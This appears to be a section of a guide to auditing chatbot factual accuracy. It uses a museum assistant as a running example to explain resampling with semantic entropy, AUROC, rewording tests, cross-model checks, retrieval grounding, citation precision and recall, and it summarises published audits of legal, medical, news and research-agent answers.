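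Suppose the auditor asks the museum's assistant ten more times when Marsh was born. Six answers give 4 March 1851, three give 14 May 1851 and one gives 9 August 1849. All three dates are false. The visitor saw the 4 March date, which four of the ten answers contradict, so a simple score for claim 4 is 0.4. If the visitor had seen the 1849 date, nine would contradict it and the score would be 0.9.

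Semantic entropy, the measure of spread in meaning that Kuhn and colleagues proposed in the same year, describes the whole set of resampled answers, so it doesn't depend on which one the visitor saw. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, set out the procedure:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
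3. Compare each later answer with one representative of every existing group, using a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. The answer joins a group only if each text follows from the other.
4. Start a new group for any answer that fits nowhere.
5. Work out the share p of the answers in each group, and calculate

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The symbol Σ means the sum over all groups. The natural logarithm, ln, gives a result in nats. Li and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which give bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

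For Marsh's birthday the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.90 nats, or 1.30 bits. Ten different dates would give the highest possible entropy for ten answers, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If the auditor asks ten times which bridge was the country's first steel bridge, and all ten answers name the town's bridge, the single group has a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 and claim 3 passes the test although it is false.

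The two-way rule in step 3 can also separate answers that don't contradict each other. "Born on 4 March 1851" implies "born in March 1851", but the second doesn't imply the first, so the software puts them in separate groups. Asking for the day, month and year avoids this. Whole paragraphs almost never mean exactly the same thing, so the auditor has to split a long answer into claims and write a question for each one. With ten resamples, the museum's five claims would take 50 requests.

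The test also depends on the sampling temperature. Li and colleagues generated the answer under test at a temperature of 0.05 and the resamples at 0.8. If the resamples had also been at 0.05, nearly all of them would have matched and almost every claim would have passed. Ten answers are a small sample. Even if all ten agree, the chance of a different answer next time could be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would still agree about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The check that Kalai and colleagues used to trigger abstentions is even weaker because it uses only two answers.

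### Measuring how well a score separates true from false

An auditor turns a score into a test by choosing a threshold and flagging every claim that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more false claims but also flags more true ones. Researchers usually judge a score over all thresholds at once, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of false claims flagged against the share of true claims flagged as the threshold is lowered.

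The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen false claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Below 0.5, true claims tend to score higher than false ones.

The museum's answer is small enough to work out by hand:

| Claim | True or false | Ten resampled answers | Entropy (nats) |
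|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened in 1887 | True | Nine say 1887, one says 1878 | 0.33 |
| 2. Marsh designed it | True | All name Marsh | 0 |
| 3. First steel bridge | False | All name this bridge | 0 |
| 4. Marsh's birth date | False | Groups of six, three and one | 0.90 |
| 5. History from 1962 | False | Ten different sources | 2.30 |

Three false claims and two true ones make six pairs. Claims 4 and 5 both score higher than both true claims, which gives four points. Claim 3 scores lower than claim 1 and ties with claim 2, which adds half a point. The AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Any threshold that catches claim 3 would flag all five claims, even though the AUROC looks respectable.

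Published results depend heavily on the questions used. Bera and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions, some with yes-or-no answers and some with no answer. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.60, and SelfCheckGPT-style comparisons reached 0.58. Answers to a yes-or-no question can have only two meanings, so the auditor should ask which bridge came first rather than whether a particular bridge did.

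Bera and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.81 by combining 31 measures, including consistency under rewording and the model's own token probabilities. That figure may overstate how well the method works, since the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.75 when they trained and tested it on one set of questions at a time. Error rates in the seven sets ranged from 27% to 85%, so the higher score may have come partly from identifying which set a question belonged to. Their software also marked an answer as wrong when its text was not similar enough to the reference, which is a crude way to judge facts.

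### Errors that come back every time

Claims 3 and 4 are examples of two kinds of error that a single AUROC combines. A varying error is a false answer that changes when the auditor resamples the question, while a repeated error keeps the same meaning in every resample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately. They took a model's answer at temperature zero, resampled the question 15 times at temperature 0.5, and called a false answer repeated only if all 15 resamples matched it in meaning.

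They then built test sets that paired right answers with just one kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
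| Probe of internal states, trained on the same set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe of internal states, trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy does so badly on repeated errors partly because of how they are defined. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the resamples agreed, so their entropy is bound to be near zero. Some right answers vary a little and score higher, which explains the values below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare resamples, and every one of them still did worse on repeated errors.

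Larger models still make repeated errors. Tan and colleagues counted varying and repeated errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A museum that moves to a larger model may therefore get fewer errors overall but find that resampling misses a larger share of them.

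The share of errors that a model repeats consistently depends on the model and on how consistency is defined. When Li and colleagues tested LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on questions about Wikipedia passages, about 12% of its errors were nearly identical in ten runs. Counting answers with the same meaning might give a higher figure. Chakrabarti's measurements suggest that some errors that follow earlier errors in a long answer may also have low entropy.

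Li and colleagues tried to make repeated errors vary by training models to word their answers in more ways. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC of semantic entropy on trivia questions rose from 0.78 to as much as 0.82. For a Qwen model it rose from 0.73 to 0.84, but ordinary training on single answers had already raised it to 0.80. The method is little help to the museum because it rents its model and needs to audit the version visitors use.

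Those models are small and no longer new. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested current ones in *Humanity's First Exam*. They asked 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, repeating each question six times. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all four variants right four times each averaged 86%.

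Requiring four right answers instead of one lowers the score sharply even when a model fails only occasionally. A question that a model gets right in five of six tries scores 83% on the single-try measure. On the strict measure it scores 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six tries leave out the failure. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed in all six tries. The rest came from questions that it failed in only some tries, which resampling could reveal.

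The published scores also indicate how often a model that fails once keeps failing. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable of the 18, failed 2.2% of single tries and failed four tries in a row 2.1% of the time. After one failure, the chance that three more tries would also fail was therefore about 95%. For the other 17 models, it was between 52% and 71%. A model may give a different wrong answer each time, so these figures don't quite measure how often it repeats an error. Most of the failures were mistakes in reading images, so the museum can't assume the same figures for local history.

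### Rewording the question

A model that gives the same false answer on every resample may still answer correctly when the auditor rewords the question. An error is recoverable if the same model answers correctly under some rewording that adds no information. For example, an auditor might replace "Which was the country's first steel bridge?" with "Which of the country's steel bridges is the oldest ever built?" Naming the correct bridge in the question would give the answer away.

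Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, turned this idea into a procedure. They took questions with known answers from two collections and kept those that a model got wrong. For each, they wrote 30 paraphrases without hints and combined them with several instructions, such as "Output only the answer", and five sampling settings. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and sorted the errors into three classes:

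- If any version of the question produced the right answer, the error was a "semantic illusion", which is a recoverable error.
- If no version did, but the model expressed uncertainty at least once, they labeled it "expressed uncertainty".
- If every version produced a wrong answer without any expression of uncertainty, they called it a "confabulation".

Researchers define "confabulation" in different ways. Kim and colleagues use it for a question that a model gets wrong under every wording, whether or not the wrong answer stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues, whose 2024 paper in *Nature* made semantic entropy widely known, used it for arbitrary false answers that change from one sample to the next. A false birth date that the model gives every time could therefore be a confabulation only under Kim and colleagues' definition.

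With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were recoverable and 36% were confabulations in Kim and colleagues' sense. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. More paraphrases can move an error from confabulation to recoverable but never back, because one right answer is enough to make an error recoverable. The count of unrecoverable errors is therefore an upper limit.

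Using ten paraphrases is worthwhile because right answers are rare even for recoverable errors. In the typical case, Gemma gave the right answer to 17% of the paraphrases and Llama to 13%. If each paraphrase has a 15% chance of success, three produce at least one right answer 39% of the time, and ten do so 80% of the time.

The same figures are a reason not to accept the majority answer, because for a typical recoverable error, more than four-fifths of the answers are wrong. Kim and colleagues could recognize the right ones because they had an answer key. An auditor without one learns only that the answers disagree, and still has to find out which is true.

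A single extra sentence may help as much as the paraphrases. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know", the share of answers that were confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. An auditor can ask each question with and without that sentence and treat any answer that turns into an abstention as doubtful. However, the labels cover only questions that the models originally got wrong, so they don't show how many right answers would also turn into abstentions.

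Kim and colleagues also used their classes to retest 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The seven that rely on signs of uncertainty missed, on average, 34% of confabulations and 36% of recoverable errors. With the labels that included the "I don't know" instruction, they missed 50% of the few remaining confabulations and still 36% of recoverable errors. The methods differed so much from one another that the gap between 34% and 36% is meaningless and the gap between 50% and 36% is only suggestive.

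The difference in correction is much clearer. The same methods corrected about 30% of recoverable errors but only 2% to 4% of confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Yet Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers and found that most of those that concluded a model needed outside knowledge had never checked whether rewording would be enough.

Rewording a question can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) began with questions that a model had answered correctly and tested whether paraphrases would change the answer. On one set of simple factual questions, GPT-5 got about 10% of those it had first answered correctly wrong after a single paraphrase, and about 25% wrong under at least one of five. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 24% to 35% and 57% to 71%.

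These rates are probably higher than an auditor would see with ordinary rewordings, because Yu and colleagues trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning but cause wrong answers. Still, an auditor who flags a claim whenever any of ten rewordings gives a different answer will flag many true claims. Scoring how much the answers disagree, as with resampling, is safer.

Some apparent disagreements between answers come from paraphrases that change the meaning of the question. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, about one in eight of their trained model's paraphrases did this, and they didn't count errors on those. Changing "Who designed the bridge?" to the ambiguous "Who built the bridge?" would be the same kind of mistake. A person should read the paraphrases before the test begins.

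### Repeating the test over time

An assistant that answers consistently all afternoon may answer differently next week, for example because the supplier has changed the model or the search engine behind it returns different pages. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports on a test designed to catch such changes. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. People marked the answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

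Consistency was one of Full Fact's five criteria for chatbot answers. A chatbot met it by giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. In one, a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

A consistency test would miss some of the more common errors, because a chatbot can repeat the same error every day for weeks. For example, chatbots have presented outdated information as current, or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. The correct answer can also change during testing, as when a bridge closes to cars. Auditors should therefore keep a dated list of events that affect the answers and check that each answer changes when it should.

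Answers may also differ between two days because of ordinary sampling variation. Suppose the assistant gives 4 March on Sunday and 14 May on Monday. Both dates appeared among the ten resamples that the auditor collected in one sitting, so the difference is not evidence that the assistant changed overnight. To check, the auditor can collect ten answers on each day. If Sunday's answers split 6, 3 and 1 across three dates and Monday's split 5, 4 and 1 across the same dates, the assistant has probably not changed. If all ten answers agree on Sunday and all ten agree on a different date on Monday, the assistant has almost certainly changed.

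### Asking another model

A second model from a different developer may not share the first one's repeated errors. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This suggests that checking answers against a second model would expose most of the errors that resampling misses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Larger and more accurate models do so even when different companies built them.

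Much of the contrast comes from what each study counts. Suppose the first model repeats errors on 100 questions. The second model answers 75 of them correctly, gives a different wrong answer to 15, and gives the same wrong answer as the first to 10. The overlap is 10% by Tan and colleagues' measure, which counts all 100 questions. *Correlated Errors* reports agreement on only the questions both models got wrong, which here is 10 out of 25, or 40%. Its data also include multiple-choice tests, where two models have only a few wrong answers to choose from. Both studies may well be right, because a second model catches many errors mainly by knowing the answer, and helps much less when neither model knows it.

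*Humanity's First Exam* adds some evidence that current models fail on the same questions. In one group of four variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models failed 78 of their 108 tries at it, but only 11 tries at the other three variants combined. In groups where at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failed tries, compared with the 43% that Kelly and colleagues would expect if each model's failures fell on a random variant. They don't report how often the wrong answers matched, so these results are stronger evidence of shared difficulty than of shared beliefs.

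For the museum, a second model would probably help with Marsh's birthday, since two models that are guessing are unlikely to choose the same date. It would help less with a widely repeated story like the steel bridge, and a panel of model judges would have the same limitation. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the auditor still has to look the claim up to find out which.

### Asking the model about its own answer

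An auditor can also ask the model whether its answer is true, instead of comparing answers. The simplest version uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as a measure of the model's confidence in its answer. In Tan and colleagues' tests, this did better than semantic entropy on repeated errors, but its AUROC was never above 0.75.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage is less reliable. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, found that models overstate their confidence. On one set of scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues reduced the gap to 13 points by combining two other measures. The first is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false".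 For the second, the model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and another program checks whether the two explanations contradict each other.

The system then runs a search only for claims that score low on at least one of the measures. This saves searches, and the system beat four other fact-checking programs in most of the paper's comparisons. But like FaStfact, it may skip the search for a popular falsehood such as claim 3.

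Asking a model to judge its own answers can work because recognizing a fact is easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models could tell the right cure from a wrong one before they could name the right one. So a model that gives a false birthday might still reject that date when an auditor asks about it directly.

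But updating a fact can undo this advantage. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new cure, the models named the new cure but still accepted the old one. An auditor should therefore ask about both alternatives. If the assistant agrees both that the bridge is open to cars and that it is closed to them, the auditor can't rely on either reply.

A probe uses the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text, rather than its words. Tan and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from these numbers whether an answer was right. The probe was the best method in their comparison, but it needs hundreds or thousands of labeled answers, and it lost accuracy when they moved it from trivia to science or the reverse. It also requires access to the internal states, which suppliers of commercial models rarely give.

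Tan and colleagues partly overcame the last obstacle. They fed the question and the first model's answer to a second, open model and trained a probe on that model's states. In detecting repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe of Qwen's own states had an AUROC of 0.83, a probe of Llama 3.1 70B had 0.87, and the two combined had 0.88. With enough labeled examples, an auditor could use the second probe alone to check a rented assistant's answers, but it might not work on local history.

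### The cost of false alarms

When a consistency test flags a claim, a person has to check it against a reference. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and the test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The test flags 80 of the false claims and 90 of the 900 true ones, so more than half of the 170 flags are false alarms. It also misses 20 false claims.

The AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. The table shows the same test applied to 1,000 claims of each kind in the museum's earlier audit, where 2% of practical claims and 25% of historical claims were false.

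| Kind of claim | False claims | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Historical | 250 | 200 | 75 | 73% |

The museum would get much more from testing historical answers. For opening hours and ticket prices, looking up every claim is probably quicker than following up six false alarms for each error.

A sensitivity of 0.8 may also be too high if the published figure comes mostly from varying errors. Suppose 30 of the 100 false claims in the first example are repeated errors, and the test flags these no more often than true claims. It then catches 56 of the 70 varying errors and 3 of the 30 repeated ones. Missed errors rise from 20 to 41, while false alarms stay the same.

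Combining two tests shifts the balance between missed errors and false alarms. If resampling and rewording each have a specificity of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.8, and one test's mistakes are independent of the other's, flagging a claim when either test does so raises the false alarms among 900 correct claims from 90 to 171. Flagging it only when both do so cuts the false alarms to 9 but catches 64 of 100 errors, compared with 80 for one test alone. In practice, both tests are likely to fail on the same difficult questions, so neither rule will change the totals by quite as much.

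The auditor should also check some of the claims that passed. In the first example, 20 of the 830 unflagged claims (2.4%) are false. A random sample of 100 would contain two or three errors on average, which is too few for a precise estimate, but the museum can add to the sample with each audit. Errors among unflagged claims deserve particular attention because many of them will be like the one about the steel bridge, repeated every time a visitor asks.

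## Grounding answers in retrieved documents and checking the support

Resampling can't expose an error that a model repeats every time, so an auditor has to check the answer against a document. Many assistants now search for documents before they answer. Grounding means giving a model documents and requiring it to base its answer on them. Developers usually do this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection or the web for each question. The answer then comes with citations, which make it quicker to check but not necessarily more accurate.

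### From the question to the citation

Before visitors ask anything, the software typically cuts each document into short passages. It turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Each question then goes through six steps, any of which can introduce an error.

| Step | What happens | A possible failure at the museum |
|---|---|---|
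| Query | The software turns the visitor's message into a search | It searches for "When was she born?" without adding Marsh's name |
| Search | It finds passages that resemble the query | The only source with Marsh's birth date isn't in the collection |
| Ranking | It puts the best matches first | A passage about a different Elin Marsh comes first |
| Passage selection | It gives the top few passages to the model | A passage about the steel bridge story ends just before the sentence that refutes it |
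| Answer | The model writes a reply | It gives Marsh's date of baptism as the date of birth |
| Citation | The model or the software attaches a source to each statement | The link leads to the wrong leaflet |

An assistant that can search the web may still answer without searching, so a search function doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is grounded. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites earlier research on chatbots with web access, in which many answers used no outside page and others drew on many pages but cited few.

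The weakest step differs between products. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, looked for the causes of faulty answers from three commercial legal research tools, counting more than one cause for an answer where necessary. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the faulty answers from LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Westlaw's main problem was faulty reasoning about the retrieved text, which contributed to 61%. A better search engine would probably have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw's tool.

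In one example, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it returned a real opinion by a different judge. They suspect that the embeddings matched because the document often used the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name was William Luther. A similarity search always has a closest match, even when the collection contains nothing relevant, so the software needs a minimum score below which it returns no passages.

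Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not which parts had been given to the model, so they often couldn't tell where an answer went wrong. The museum can avoid this by storing the passages the model was given along with its answer.

### What a cited passage changes for the auditor

When a claim has a citation, the auditor can start by checking whether the cited passage supports it, which is easier than finding a source and determining whether the claim is true. A passage supports a claim if someone who read only that passage would have enough evidence to accept it.

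This saves a lot of work even if grounding doesn't reduce the number of errors. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, 10 of them false, and looking up each claim from scratch takes 20 minutes. Checking them all takes about 33 hours. Now suppose each claim comes with a passage that takes two minutes to read, and 16 of the passages fail to support their claims, of which nine are true and seven are false. Reading every passage and looking up those 16 claims takes under nine hours.

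The other three false claims pass because the assistant took them from documents that are wrong. But a museum has far fewer leaflets than conversations, so it can check each leaflet once against better sources. A single mistake in a leaflet may have caused dozens of bad answers.

How much work a citation saves the auditor depends on how precise it is. A link to a 300-page history still leaves the auditor most of the work. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents (programs that search the web and write reports) should link every key claim to specific evidence and keep contradictions visible. A log of an agent's searches is not enough, because it doesn't show which page is supposed to establish which claim.

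### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures summarise how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Statements that need no source, such as "I hope this helps", don't count.

Suppose the museum's assistant makes 10 statements about the town's bridges and attaches 12 citations. The auditor finds that eight statements have full support and nine citations support their statements (one statement has two good ones). Recall is 8/10, or 80%, and precision is 9/12, or 75%.

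Either measure is easy to improve if the other is allowed to fall. If the assistant attached one sound citation to one of ten statements and left the rest uncited, precision would be 100% and recall 10%. If it attached every retrieved passage to every statement, recall would probably rise but precision would fall sharply, and the reader would have to search all the passages for support.

High precision can also come from unnecessary citations. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, is in a coma. The answer had five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", which merely repeated the question, and none for "three months", the fact requested. The auditor should therefore check first whether the central claim has a source.

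The support for a sentence with several facts may be spread across passages. If one passage names Marsh as the bridge's designer and another gives the year it opened, neither alone supports the sentence "Marsh's bridge opened in 1887." The auditor should therefore split sentences into claims before counting how many are supported.

Neither measure is an error rate, because a statement can be true even if its citation is missing or misplaced, and false even if the cited source supports it.

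### Support and truth

An answer can be faithful to a document that is wrong, as when the assistant repeats the leaflet's story about the first steel bridge. If the assistant also cites the leaflet, the answer scores 100% on both citation recall and citation precision even though the claim is false.

In legal research, Magesh and colleagues call an answer "misgrounded" if it is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it or doesn't apply. They count such answers as hallucinations, along with incorrect ones, because the citation would mislead a lawyer who relied on it. An auditor who wants a factual error rate has to count misgrounded answers separately, since they are correct.

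A real source that supports a true claim may still be unsuitable. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, treats whether a source is adequate for the reader's intended use as a separate question from whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. Adequacy depends on the study's design, date and population, among other things. For example, a trial in healthy young adults may establish exactly what the chatbot wrote about a drug but be a poor guide for an 80-year-old patient.

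### Citations chosen after the answer

A passage can support a true claim without having influenced it. The model may produce the answer from what it learned in training and then attach whichever passage fits. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Some systems work this way by design, writing the answer first and searching for sources afterwards.

Software sometimes chooses a citation to match an answer it already has. A visitor who only wants to know when a bridge opened loses nothing by this if the cited passage is reliable and establishes the date. But for an auditor, such a citation is weaker evidence, since the software may have passed over several documents that disagree. And if the answer came from the model's training, correcting the cited document won't change the answer.

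Researchers can't observe directly where an answer came from, so they alter the documents and watch what changes. Wallat and colleagues planted words from a model's answer in another passage to see whether the citation would move there. They reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and set out its steps:

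1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence into a passage that the model didn't cite for it. The original passage stays in place.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether the sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

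Citations moved in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall, so those rewards evidently didn't teach them to cite what they had used.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original test lacked, checking how often the same passages were cited without the planted words. In one version, they planted the words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and 79% to 90% of the altered passages appeared among the citations. That high rate does not by itself show post-rationalization, because the rate without the planted words was 100%, as they had chosen only passages that the answer already cited. The 57% from the original study is hard to interpret because it has no such control.

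The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite an otherwise irrelevant document. Even the controlled figures don't show that the answers came from memory, because the planted words often contain part of the answer, which gives the model some reason to cite the passage.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where an answer came from. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both an answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model must have used the passages if it gives the false value, and has answered from memory if it gives the original.

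Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share, at 15.7%. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

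These rates depend on how implausible the false date is. The 14-billion-parameter model answered from memory in 8.5% of cases when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and in 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A low rate of answering from memory isn't always better, because it is sensible to ignore a passage that puts an event two centuries too late.

In about a quarter of all cases, the same model's answer gave both the date in the passage and the date from its training, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. Without them, the share of answers from memory would rise from 13% to 20%. If a visitor's question retrieves a misprinted leaflet, an answer that points out the conflict is the most useful of the three outcomes.

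The researchers then gave the edited passages to a standard support checker, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It couldn't tell which answers came from memory, and three similar checkers did no better. For one model, the checker gave answers from memory a higher average support score (0.33) than answers from the passages (0.21). The paper calls this failure unavoidable because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. In this test, however, every cited answer from memory led to a passage with a different value, which a careful reader would have noticed. The result mainly shows that these checkers can overlook a wrong date.

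The paper's argument does hold for ordinary use. If the leaflet and the model's training data both give 1887, the passage supports the claim whichever source the model used, and a reader can't tell from the text which one it was.

The museum can run the experiment itself because it controls the documents. The auditor makes a test copy of the collection, changes 1887 to 1889 everywhere and asks the model when the bridge opened. If the model answers 1887, the date didn't come from the test copy. The auditor also has to change the titles. Abbas and colleagues left them unedited at first, which roughly doubled the rates they measured.

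### Audits of legal, medical and news answers

Magesh and colleagues did their study because legal publishers were advertising retrieval as a solution to hallucination, with claims such as "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Of their 202 legal questions, they wrote or adapted 162 and took the other 40 word for word from an existing benchmark and bar exam practice materials. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that nobody could accuse them of selecting ones the tools had failed. They pasted each question into the tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who hadn't seen the original grades, agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48.

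| Tool | Accurate, with a valid source | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

"Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without a source. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave so few complete answers that nearly half of those were hallucinated. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for errors.

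All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates don't reflect how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary legal work, and the products have changed since. The study is still good evidence against the tools' advertising. LexisNexis counted a citation as hallucination-free if it linked to a real case, even if the case didn't support the answer.

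Medical answers can also cite working links that don't support their claims. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe SourceCheckup, a pipeline that compares medical statements with the sources a model cites for them. They asked seven models 800 common medical questions and checked 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

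Those last two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, even an answer with only two statements would have a 51% chance of containing an unsupported one, and most medical answers are longer. Some answers are therefore probably well sourced throughout, while others contain several unsupported statements.

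*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest study of news answers, used only human judges. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The study, by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, extended an earlier one by the BBC.

According to the press release from EBU (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of answers had major problems with accuracy, including outdated information. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. In the full report by EBU and BBC, its rate was 72%, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If the four assistants contributed equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

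On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the earlier study to 37%, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The judges worked for organisations whose articles the assistants use and sometimes misquote, so they had an interest in the outcome but were also well placed to recognise a misquotation. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. That would be useful because people no longer use the assistants tested in 2025.

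### Research agents that write cited reports

A research agent may run dozens of searches and cite hundreds of pages in one report. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write such reports and then opened every cited page. Software checked whether each link worked, and a model judge decided whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it. The table covers six of the models.

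| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who clicks a few links and finds sensible pages would learn almost nothing about the last column. Newer models aren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below its predecessor.

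The last column, which the paper calls "factual accuracy", measures whether the cited page supports the sentence. A true sentence therefore fails if the page doesn't contain the fact, and a false one passes if the page contains the same mistake. The method may also be too strict. When several sentences share one citation at the end, the software attaches it to all of them, although the writer may have meant it only for the last.

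Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching two of the models could do. With a limit of two tool calls (searches or page visits), the cited pages supported the facts roughly 80% of the time for both models. With a limit of 150, support fell to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4, although the links still worked and the pages stayed relevant. The two-call figures may rest on very few citations (GPT-5.4's 78.6% would be 11 out of 14), but support also fell between 10 calls and 150 in both models. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

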